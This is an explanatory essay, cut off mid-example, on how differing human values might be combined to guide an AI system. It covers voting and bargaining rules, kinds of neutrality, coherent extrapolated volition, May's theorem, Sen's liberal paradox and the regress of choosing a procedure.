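# Neutral procedures and the regress problem in combining human values for AI systems

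## What it means to combine people's values for an AI system

Value aggregation means turning the differing values or preferences of many people into one guide for an AI system's behaviour. A developer typically trains a single model and offers it to millions of people who disagree about religion, politics and how to live, and the model has to respond in some way when one of them raises a disputed matter. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether anyone can decide how such a system should behave without some people imposing their views on others. A fair procedure seems the natural way to do this. People could vote, bargain, or give each moral outlook a share of the influence over the decision.

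Procedures that look fair give different answers to the same question, so somebody has to choose among them. That choice seems to need the kind of value judgment that the procedure was supposed to avoid. Using a second procedure to choose the first leads to a regress of procedures, in which each procedure needs another to choose or justify it.

### One essay and three responses

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a one-sided essay on a contested moral question, such as one arguing that the law should permit assisted dying. The assistant can (A) write the essay in full, (B) write it and add the opposing case, or (C) decline and explain why.

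Developers' published documents give some support to all three responses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a public rulebook for its models. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, its defaults include presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, which points towards A, and assuming an objective point of view, which is closer to B. Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, drew up a set of principles from public input, and one principle in its *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) favours balanced responses, which again suggests B. Some support for C comes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should behave. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lets the model turn a task down as a "transparent conscientious objector". OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its defaults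 "will not work for all users and contexts".

Now let 100 people rank the three responses. The numbers are invented, but the reasons behind them are familiar enough.

| People | Ranking, best to worst | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | An adult asked for an essay and should get it |
| 35 | C, B, A | A system that talks to millions should not write advocacy |
| 25 | B, C, A | Readers should meet both sides, or neither |

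The full list of everyone's rankings is a profile. An aggregation rule assigns a decision to every possible profile. If the rule counts first choices, A wins with 40. If it drops the option with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off between the other two, B goes out, its 25 supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If it compares the options two at a time, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. This makes B the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Each of the three responses therefore wins under one of the rules, even though the profile is the same.

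These are three of a great many possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the total as *l* to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of possible profiles and *l* the number of possible decisions. Three people who rank three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and with three possible winners for each profile there are 3 to the power 216 rules, or roughly 1 followed by 103 zeros. Most of these rules are absurd, and discarding them without being arbitrary requires stating conditions that a rule must meet. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, four modest-looking conditions leave only majority rule.

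Voting is one family of procedures. It works on rankings or scores and, in the usual versions, gives every person's the same weight.

Bargaining treats people, or blocs of them, as parties with something to trade. A bargaining solution picks one of the feasible agreements, given what each party would get if the talks failed (the disagreement point). The 40 and the 35 might settle on A for students preparing a debate and C for accounts that post essays in bulk, an outcome that no ballot listed.

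A third approach weights moral theories instead of people. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in a theory centred on personal freedom and 40 per cent confident in one centred on preventing harm gives the theories that much say over the essay. In a moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in those proportions, and the delegates vote or bargain. Someone must still decide whose confidence sets the proportions. Ordinary voting raises a similar question, since Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that designers must also decide whose values count (standing) and how to measure them.

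### Four things called neutrality

Defenders of a procedure often recommend it as neutral, and the word covers at least four properties.

A rule is neutral between persons, or anonymous, if swapping two people's inputs never changes the result. A rule that always follows one fixed person's ranking fails this test. A rule is neutral between option labels, or formally neutral, if relabelling the options only relabels the result. If the assistant declines unless two thirds of people want the essay written, the rule is not formally neutral, because it favours declining. That need not be a fault, since criminal courts deliberately favour acquittal.

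All three rules in the essay example are anonymous and, leaving ties aside, formally neutral, yet they pick three different winners. So neither property can be a reason to choose one rule over the others.

The other two kinds of neutrality concern contested values themselves, and together they make up substantive neutrality. Political philosophers developed them in arguments about the state, but they apply fairly easily to an assistant. A decision is neutral in its effects if it leaves no contested value better or worse placed than its rivals. It is very hard to see how any response to the essay request could achieve this. Option A makes persuasion easier for anyone who wants it. Option B presents the question as open, which a person who thinks it closed will regard as taking a side. Option C gives an advantage to people who can write well without help. Most defenders of state neutrality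 mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, though the philosopher Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly.

Neutrality in justification is the more popular demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a version in which the state should not justify its actions by appeal to ideas of the good life on which reasonable people disagree. A developer who accepted this could adopt B because it reduces complaints from all sides, but not because an examined life is better than an unexamined one. That may not satisfy anyone, however. The entry gives the example of a government that promotes one religion to keep the peace. The action favors one religion even though the reason for it is neutral, so some defenders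 of neutrality now want to constrain means as well as reasons.

Principles can also be neutral when the argument for them is not. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* recounts Charles Larmore's reading of John Stuart Mill, on which Mill's principles do not favour any conception of the good life, but his argument for them relies on the value of individuality, which many people reject. *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024) goes further, arguing that what neutrality requires in a given sphere of life depends on substantive and controversial judgments about human goods. This claim comes from perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of living, and defenders of neutrality would resist it. If they are right, even a neutral justification rests on a contested judgment.

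If the 35 people who want C expect the vote to go to A, anonymity gives them nothing new, because everyone already counts their votes equally and they still expect to lose. Formal neutrality may even hurt them, because a head start for C would suit them better. They want neutrality in effects. They can't have it on a single essay, because the three responses exclude one another, and the nearest substitute is a share of the outcomes over many requests. If they can't get that, they can still ask for neutrality in justification, meaning a reason for the rule that does not start by assuming they are wrong about advocacy. A designer who answers that the rule treats all voters and all options alike has not met either of these demands.

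### How a regress can end

If the designer picks pairwise comparison, B wins, and one of the 40 people who wanted A might ask why. The designer could answer that the method meets certain fairness conditions. The objector could then ask why those conditions matter and not others, and any further answer is open to the same question.

An infinite regress, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, is a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to the next. There are three ways to respond when reasons threaten to form such a series:

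- Infinitism accepts the series. Behind each reason stands another, without end.
- Coherentism lets the reasons run in a circle or a web. Pairwise comparison might be the right rule because people would choose it by pairwise comparison, or because it fits with everything else they believe about fairness.
- Foundationalism stops at something that has no further proof, for instance that each person's view matters equally.

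The entry's example of borrowed sugar shows the worry about the endless series. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who had borrowed it from Craig, who had borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody is missing one. Justification looks similar, because if each rule only borrows its authority from the rule above it and there is no top rule, nothing explains where the authority came from.

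Not every regress is a fault, though. Every natural number has a successor, for example, and this causes no problem. The philosopher Ricki Bliss argues that an endless chain can explain each of its members without explaining why there is a chain at all, so whether the regress is harmful depends on what one wants to explain. A designer who only wants a reason for each rule could accept an endless series of reasons. But the person who lost the vote wants to know why any of these rules should bind her, which is a question about the whole chain. An endless series probably doesn't answer that question, which leaves circular justification or a stopping point.

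### Deciding and justifying

"Who picks the rule?" and "why this rule?" are easy to run together, and each starts a regress of its own.

The regress of deciding is about authority. In a democracy, as Baum puts it, the question is who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Voting cannot determine who votes in the very first vote. Baum concludes that AI designers cannot hand these questions to the AI either, because how the AI answers them depends on how somebody set it up.

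In practice this regress always ends. A company that wants to release an assistant has to stop debating how to decide at some point, and then a particular group of people makes the choice. Anthropic, for example, wrote the constitution that it describes as "the final authority on our vision for Claude". One can trace the company's authority back a few steps, to its directors and the law under which it operates, but the chain is short and ends with people who were not elected by everyone the model affects.

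The regress of justifying is about reasons, so it doesn't stop just because somebody has made a decision. The 40 people who wanted A may know who chose pairwise comparison and still have heard no good reason for it. Conversely, everyone might agree that pairwise comparison is the best rule and still object to a private company imposing it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known early attempt to keep designers' own values out of a powerful AI system. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the first goal to give a superintelligent machine. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is for box B because he would ask for that box if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to all of humankind.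 The machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it acts where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky measures agreement by how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as by how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. He also wants it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about, and where people's wishes diverge unpredictably, he wants the system to hold back and leave options open. This caution is sensible for a machine about to make vast changes to the world, but it helps less with the essay, where holding back amounts to option C, the response that 40 of the 100 people like least.

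His motive was partly fairness. The programmers, he writes, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a machine and honestly wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side could usefully tell the other to adopt its values. The advice both sides could give each other is to distrust their present selves and include everyone, so he takes that advice himself.

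Baum finds two further motives in this line of work. Some designers would rather leave ethics to society than wrestle with it themselves, and some expect a crowd to reach better answers than an individual would. The second motive is hard to reconcile with the appeal to fairness, because calling the crowd's answers better requires a standard that did not come from the crowd. Some developers still want to avoid imposing their own values. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

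Yudkowsky anticipated the regress. CEV is only an "initial dynamic", a starting process meant mainly to find out what process people would want in its place and then become that process. He therefore rejected the simpler plan of giving each individual their own wish, because it would have permanently fixed the programmers' rules for how one person's wishes affect another's. He had second thoughts about his own rules for weighing agreement for the same reason. They amounted to a rule of compromise, which is almost impossible to remove if people must first compromise on removing it.

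The regress of decisions stops with the programmers, who choose the starting process, while the regress of justifications is circular, since a process is acceptable if the people it models would endorse it. Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and grants that different reasonable starting points might settle into different end states, each best by its own standard. He would accept any of these end states that was a nice place to live, but none of the processes he describes supplies that standard.

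## The argument that every procedure rests on contested values

Defenders of the regress argument hold that every procedure, and not only coherent extrapolated volition, depends on a value judgment that the procedure itself cannot supply. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. People disagree about how an AI system should behave, and some of this disagreement would survive full information and honest argument.
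2. On some disputed questions, the available procedures give different outcomes.
3. Neither logic nor non-moral fact shows which procedure is the right one.
4. So whoever chooses a procedure has to make a value judgment.
5. Whatever that judgment is, some of the people it affects can reasonably reject it.

If the argument is right, no procedure can settle the dispute on grounds that everyone has to accept. Using a second procedure to choose the first only restarts the argument at premise 2. Someone can accept the argument and still think that some procedures are much better than others, but nobody can show this to a determined objector without relying on a value she may not share.

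### Where each premise can fail

Premise 1 requires lasting disagreement. If people disagreed about the assisted dying essay only because half of them had the facts wrong, better information would solve the problem and nobody would need a voting rule. Yudkowsky partly denies this premise when he hopes that people's wishes would converge if they knew more. So does anyone who hopes to find principles that everyone would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, replies that people can disagree about what they would choose in that position and about whether an imaginary choice should count for much, which makes the imagined agreement another contested theory.

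The essay example is enough to make premise 2 true, since the premise requires only one such profile. The premise's practical importance depends on how often such profiles occur. If 51 of the 100 people had put B first, B would have won on first choices, in the run-off and in the pairwise comparison, so the choice among those three rules would not have changed the result. The political scientist William Riker thought conflicts between rules were serious enough to discredit the idea of a popular will, while his critics think they are rare in practice.

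Premise 3 is harder to deny than it looks. A theorem can prove that only one rule meets certain conditions, as May's does for two options, but people can accept the proof without caring about the conditions. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) describes many methods with no clear way to choose among them in advance, and looks for a good "rule picking rule". Economists have long studied a related idea, that a good rule should choose itself. Epistemic proceduralists, who judge a procedure partly by how often it reaches correct decisions, can say that its accuracy is a matter of fact. That is true once there is a standard of correctness, but on moral questions people usually disagree about the standard too. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, might add that one procedure is in fact the fair one. She may be right, but she is then making the moral judgment that, according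 to premise 4, she must make.

Premise 4 follows only if somebody chooses a rule for a reason. Picking a rule at random would still require someone to decide which rules to include and with what odds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists random choice alongside equal weighting, consensus and help for the worst-off as methods with "different normative priorities". Keeping the software's default rule doesn't avoid the choice either, at least for a developer who knows that the rule could be changed.

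Premise 5 is the weakest because it depends so heavily on the word "reasonably". If a reasonable person is just someone consistent and well informed, she can reject almost any value judgment, including that people count equally. But she can also reject the demand that a procedure be acceptable to everyone, and her objection depends on that demand. Robinson finds a similar fault in the rule that nobody may presuppose a contested moral claim when deciding amid moral disagreement. People also disagree about how to decide, so under this rule no decision would be legitimate.

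If a reasonable person is instead defined as someone who already accepts others as her equals, then she cannot reasonably reject some value judgments, and premise 5 is false. Defenders of equal respect and of public justification both rely on a definition like this, but they still have to explain why the people it excludes should accept it.

### What designers settle before anyone votes

Baum's paper, published online in 2017 and in print in 2020, gives examples of how designers' advance choices about standing, measurement and aggregation can each go wrong.

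One contested choice is who has standing, meaning whose values count. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and if they learned their values only from people, they could continue the abuse of animals in factory farms, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better or, in the extreme case, set them free. Future generations have no say unless someone represents them, and an AI that ignored them might use up resources to benefit people now alive. Giving AI systems standing could instead give them too much influence, because anyone can copy a program, and with one vote per copy the copies could outvote all humans combined.

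Measuring values is difficult even for a single person. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which annual rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity. At minus 6 per cent, a harm fifty years away counts for about 22 times as much as the same harm today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

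Measuring what people would think after long reflection may not help. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want human extinction before he began reasoning about it, and thinks that in this case the unreflective view was better.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when nobody thinks about aggregation. It learned from each message that Twitter users sent it, so the people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. One vote per person might have prevented this, but it would not settle a conflict between someone who thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and someone who thinks driving must never be restricted. If each rejects any trade-off, their preferences are infinitely strong in opposite directions, and a designer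 who caps that strength misrepresents them both.

These cases are good evidence that the choices matter, but weaker evidence that sensible designs would differ much, since Baum picks many of them for their extreme results. They also depend on the reader agreeing that extinction or an obscene chatbot is a bad result. That helps his argument, because a designer who avoids such results is using values that did not come from the vote.

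Baum concludes that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views but cannot prevent it entirely, and that an AI following a fixed moral theory might behave much like one following a vote if both count future generations. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for setting principles openly instead. Majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and a system trained on "aggregate preference" may only reflect the people whom a company could afford to survey. But open principles also need a defence, as Baum says of any predetermined view. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) adds that people could manipulate society's values to bias an AI that follows them. Telling good manipulation from bad would again require ethical judgment.

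Designers might instead leave the choice of rule to the AI. Du (2026) tested this in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* with three recent language models and pairs of users choosing among five options. In one case, the first user rated the options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest total, 10. The fourth is best for the worse-off user, since both users rate it 4 and every other option gets 2 or less from at least one of them. When the users let the models decide how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended the third option and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended the fourth.

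Across 600 such conflicts with randomly generated ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total 79 per cent of the time, Claude 53 per cent and Qwen 81 per cent. The models could apply both rules, and made no mistakes in a separate test when told which one to use. When Du repeated an identical prompt that left the method open, the recommendation changed in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Du selected the profiles so that the two rules would conflict, so the figures do not measure how often they do. But the results support Baum's claim about delegation, because a company that leaves the rule to the model still influences the outcome through its choice of model, perhaps without knowing in which direction.

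When the users kept the decision for themselves, the same models instead almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked how to proceed. This makes the choice of rule visible, but two users who disagree about the rule still have no agreed way to choose an option.

### Moral choices that move out of sight

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's judgments only moves the moral choices, often to where they are harder to see. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.) To show this, they distinguish three kinds of aggregation and apply them to a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War.

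Value aggregation combines the considerations for and against each option. In one example, a plus marks a consideration that favours the option, a minus marks one that counts against it, and a zero marks one that makes no difference.

| Option | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | 0 | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

If the system counts the pluses, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it looks only at the most decisive consideration for each option, and treats history as decisive against removal and the child's nakedness as decisive against leaving the post up, the options tie with a minus each. The system also needs a rule for which options are permissible. If an option needs two pluses, the system may only leave the post up, but if a single minus is a veto, it may do neither.

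Uncertainty aggregation combines verdicts across possible situations and moral outlooks, weighted by how probable each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is 60 per cent confident in an outlook centred on open information, under which leaving the post up scores 2 and removing it scores −1. It is 40 per cent confident in an outlook centred on dignity, under which the scores are −4 and 1. The expected score of leaving the post up is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−4) = −0.4, and that of removing it is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. The system would therefore narrowly favour removal, whereas one that followed only the more probable outlook would leave the post up.

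Choice aggregation, the third kind, combines people's rankings of the options. A platform that asks its users to vote doesn't avoid the other two kinds, because each voter still has to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record and guess who will see the post. The total shows how many people chose each side but not how they decided. Training a model on people's ratings can make the weighing even harder to see, because it ends up inside the model.

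Some decisions may not belong to the group. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her own phone to block it. A vote among all phone owners would override her for no good reason. Which matters to leave to individuals is also a moral question that a vote cannot settle.

Written principles do not remove the difficulty. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, notes that a constitution for an AI system is itself a product of aggregation, so the same questions return "one level up", and that someone has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

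Baum and Slavkovik want to keep aggregation but make its assumptions explicit and the whole process open to challenge and revision. This is good advice, and it gives the people who lost the vote on the essay a way to contest the result. But revision also needs rules. In the essay profile, 60 of the 100 people prefer B to A. If the assistant started with A and any change needed a two-thirds majority, those 60 could not remove A, however often they challenged it. A simple majority rule would let them remove A, but it would give less protection to anyone who relied on A.

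### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson approaches the problem by asking what kind of disagreement a moral one is. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI that advises them should treat their opinions as evidence. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, neither of them is mistaken and the AI should look for a compromise. Now suppose that Emma thinks she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Robinson sees three ways for an AI to handle this:

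- A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, largely ignoring who believes what.
- A compromise solution uses their views as inputs to a fair method, such as a vote.
- An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is right. If the AI puts the chance of a duty at one half, and thinks that neglecting a real duty is much worse than giving needlessly, it will tell them to give.

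She thinks moral solutions are the weakest, since they either impose a contested theory or depend on agreement that may not exist. It is harder to choose between the other two. People may also disagree about which to use, and the AI then needs a method for resolving that disagreement. It could treat their opinions about methods as evidence, conclude that compromise is best, and hold a vote on the original question. But people could also dispute treating those opinions as evidence. She writes that the AI "will have to start somewhere", however many layers of disagreement there are.

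Robinson proposes choosing the starting point by moral risk, meaning how likely we are to get things morally wrong and how much would be lost if we did. The least risky starting point will vary from case to case. A compromise on healthcare that inferred people's preferences from their Amazon purchases might be riskier than an epistemic method that consulted moral philosophers. With better information about what people want, the compromise might be safer.

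A designer can use moral risk to pick a method and so end the regress of deciding, but the regress of justifying remains. Someone confident in utilitarianism will see little risk in building it in, as Robinson recognises, while someone who rejects it will see a great deal. Even two people who agreed on every probability and every loss could disagree about what it means to minimise risk. Suppose one design has a 10 per cent chance of a moral loss of 100, and another has a 50 per cent chance of a loss of 30. The first has the lower expected loss, at 10 rather than 15, but its worst possible loss is 100 rather than 30.

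So the proposal is another step in the regress, though probably a useful one. People who will never agree on a moral theory may still agree that some mistakes would be disastrous, and a designer can avoid those first. Robinson says only that supporters of all three solutions could perhaps accept the principle, and that it may not be enough to choose between the solutions.

### From "no view is correct" to "treat all views equally"

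Some moral anti-realists, who think there are no objective moral facts, hope to reach a neutral procedure more directly. They reason that if no moral view is objectively correct, a designer should not prefer one, so the system should treat all views equally. Robinson suspects that some AI researchers favour compromise for this sort of reason.

Anti-realism about values does not imply that every view should get equal weight. A designer who thinks no view about the essay is correct could weight them all equally, but her anti-realism also allows her to toss a coin or build in the view she likes. To rule out the last option, she needs a further premise, such as "when no view is objectively better, nobody should impose theirs on others", which is itself a value judgment of the kind she called non-objective.

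The instruction to treat views equally is also unclear, because it could mean giving one vote to each ranking or one to each person. The essay's example has three rankings, held by 40, 35 and 25 people. Counting first choices produces a three-way tie if each ranking gets one vote, but A wins if each person does. The usual argument for democracy is that people should be treated equally, and a claim about the status of their opinions does not establish that.

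Philosophers have found the same gap in arguments that infer tolerance from relativism. Metaethical relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of a society or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that a relativist cannot call tolerance an objective duty, and that "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. Believing in objective morality does not commit anyone to intolerance either, since a person can think another society is wrong and still think she ought not to interfere.

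The philosopher David Wong tried to fill the gap with a "justification principle", which says roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Relativism can then support not interfering. If a society restricts its press for the good of the community, and its values differ deeply enough from ours, we may be unable to justify interference to its members by appealing to logic or fact. But the argument depends mostly on the principle itself. Wong took it from Kant, who was no relativist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who rejects Kant's view that morality is objective still has a reason to keep the principle. Wong thought other considerations might support it.

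An anti-realist can give a better reply by admitting the extra premise without trying to derive it. The usual model is Hans Kelsen, a legal theorist who defended democracy in the twentieth century. According to *Compromised truth* (Sferrazza Papa, 2023), he held that democratic pluralism and moral relativism are inseparable, which looks like the faulty inference again. But the philosopher Ota Weinberger, in a passage reproduced by E-International Relations, reads Kelsen as a relativist who does not deny values but treats them as decisions that nobody can demonstrate by knowledge alone. On this reading, an anti-realist can commit to giving people an equal say, act on that commitment and argue for it without claiming to have proved it.

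This is consistent. When she faces someone who rejects equality, she is no worse placed than a realist, who cannot prove it to him either. But she can no longer claim to have reached a neutral procedure from scepticism alone, because her chain of reasons ends in a commitment. That will satisfy the people who share the commitment, but how many do is an empirical question that cannot be settled by a theory of moral truth.

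## Majority rule and formal neutrality between options

A designer who commits to giving people an equal say still needs a rule for turning their views into a decision. One hope is that equality alone determines the rule. The designer states what treating voters and options impartially requires, as conditions that social choice theorists call axioms, and looks for rules that meet them. If only one does, she can adopt it without claiming that one response to the user is better than another.

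With two options this very nearly works, as May (1952) showed in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*.

### May's theorem

Suppose the assistant can either write the one-sided essay on assisted dying or decline. Record each person's view as 1 if she prefers writing, −1 if she prefers declining and 0 if she is indifferent. A rule takes everyone's numbers and returns 1 (write), −1 (decline) or 0 (a tie). Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, sets out the four conditions of May's theorem in this form:

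- Decisiveness: the rule returns exactly one of the three results for every possible profile.
- Anonymity: shuffling the numbers among the people changes nothing.
- Neutrality: reversing every 1 and −1 reverses the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and one person moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins outright.

Simple majority rule, under which the option with more supporters wins and equal numbers tie, is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Checking that it meets them is easy, and the proof that no other rule does takes three steps.

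1. Only the counts matter. By anonymity, it makes no difference who holds which view, so the result depends only on how many people are on each side and how many are indifferent.
2. Equal counts tie. Suppose 49 people want the essay, 49 want the assistant to decline and 2 are indifferent, and suppose the rule returns "write". Now reverse everyone's view. By neutrality, the rule must return "decline". But there are still 49 people on each side, so by step 1 it must also return "write". It can't return both, so the original result was not "write". The same argument excludes "decline", which leaves a tie.
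3. One more vote breaks the tie. If one of the 2 indifferent people comes to favour writing, positive responsiveness makes "write" the winner at 50 to 49. If the other joins her, it still wins, at 51 to 49. Adding votes like this produces every possible majority for writing, and neutrality gives the same result for declining.

Anyone who wants a different rule therefore has to say which condition they would give up. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) cite the political philosopher Charles Beitz, who thought that anonymity and neutrality together express a basic idea of political fairness, namely that a method should treat each person's preference equally.

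### Giving up one condition

For each condition, Hansen gives a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three, which shows that no three of the conditions imply the fourth.

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the other three | Result at 50 to 50 | Result at 60 to 40 for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simple majority | Tie | Write |
| Decisiveness | Majority, but equal numbers adopt both options | Both at once | Write |
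| Anonymity | Majority, but one particular person has two votes | Whatever that person wants | Write |
| Neutrality | Writing needs more than two thirds | Decline | Decline |
| Positive responsiveness | An option needs everyone's vote | Tie | Tie |

Only the two-thirds rule has serious defenders. Many institutions have rules of this kind, usually to protect the status quo. The United States Congress, for example, needs two thirds of each house to override a presidential veto, and many American states require more than a simple majority of legislators to raise taxes. Goodin and List think such a bias can be right but needs its own justification. Otherwise the losers can complain that the favoured option could not have got two thirds of the votes either.

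An unreleased assistant has no status quo to protect. A designer could say that declining is the natural default, but the people who want the essay would call this taking a side. She could instead require a two-thirds majority for either option. A 60 to 40 vote would then count as a tie. Goodin and List prove that no rule can treat the options alike, give minorities a veto and avoid such ties. A parliament can postpone a tied question, but the assistant has to respond to the user somehow. If it declines in the meantime, the even-handed rule has the same effect as a rule that makes declining the default.

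Positive responsiveness is not really a condition of impartiality. Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) replaces it with the weaker requirement that gaining support never hurts an option. Anonymity and neutrality then allow any quota above half. With 100 voters and nobody indifferent, the quota could be any number from 51 to 101, and at 101 every vote ends in a tie. So treating people and options equally does not by itself lead to majority rule. The designer must also think a single vote should be enough to break a tie, which is a view about how readily a group should act.

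### What the two-option case leaves out

The theorem takes as given what each vote records, which two options are on the ballot, and that neither option has a prior claim, all of which people can dispute.

Votes of 1, 0 and −1 do not record strength of preference. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer that the assistant write the essay, and 40 prefer, twice as strongly, that it decline. Majority rule favours the essay, 60 to 40, but weighting votes by each person's stake favours declining, 80 to 60. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that weights proportional to people's stakes maximise total utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To use such weights, a designer would have to compare one person's stakes with another's, and people would have a reason to exaggerate. Majority rule also allows the same 40 people to lose every time, which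 is one argument for lotteries.

Goodin and List (2004) point out in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that when a real decision has only two options, it is often because somebody narrowed the list undemocratically. In the first essay profile, declining beat the one-sided essay head to head but lost to the two-sided essay, which added the opposing case. Anyone able to keep the two-sided essay off the ballot could have used a neutral vote to make the assistant decline.

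Somebody also decides whether people vote on issues one at a time or in packages. Suppose 100 people must choose between a permissive assistant, which allows three kinds of request, and a restrictive one, which refuses all three. Each person picks the package that matches her views on at least two of the three issues.

| People | One-sided essays | Crude jokes | Advice on drug doses | Preferred package |
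|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Permissive |
| 20 | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Permissive |
| 20 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Permissive |
| 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Restrictive |

The permissive package wins by 60 to 40, but on each separate issue 60 people want the assistant to refuse. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. May's theorem supports majority rule equally for the vote on packages and the three votes on issues, so it gives no reason to choose one method over the other.

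### Rights and Sen's liberal paradox

Formal neutrality also treats a right and its denial as equal options. If people vote on whether adults may read a certain book, a neutral rule gives "yes" and "no" the same chance and lets 51 people forbid the other 49 to read it. Someone who thinks that reading is each person's own business will want a rule that isn't neutral here, just as Baum and Slavkovik want to leave a phone's nudity filter to its owner.

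The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that rights conflict with a condition much weaker than majority rule. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or neither does. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for neither to read it. Prude's first choice is for neither to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

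Suppose each person's preference settles whether he himself reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society should rank "Lewd reads" above "neither". Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so society should rank "neither" above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so if society respects unanimous preferences (the weak Pareto principle), it must also rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that no rule can work for every possible set of individual preferences, avoid such circles, respect unanimity and give at least two people each the final say over at least one pair of options.

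One reply is that Lewd and Prude are meddling, and the conflict disappears if people care only about their own reading. A designer can't count on that, because many disputes about AI systems are about what other people should be able to get from them. Another reply is that Sen misdescribes rights. On a common alternative view, a right is a freedom to choose one's own actions, not a power over how society ranks outcomes. This is probably closer to what most people mean by a right. But if Lewd and Prude each do as they like, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. The designer still has to decide whether to protect their freedom to choose or give them the outcome they both prefer.

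### Three options and three winners

May thought his result also covered choices among more than two options, since a group's preferences between every pair would determine its choice from all of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise preferences form a consistent ranking. He added that with more than two options "many methods of choice satisfy all of May's conditions".

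The next example, also with invented numbers, involves another 100 people and the original three responses: write the essay (A), write it with the opposing case (B), or decline (C).

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 21 | A, C, B |
| 5 | B, A, C |
| 21 | B, C, A |
| 30 | C, B, A |

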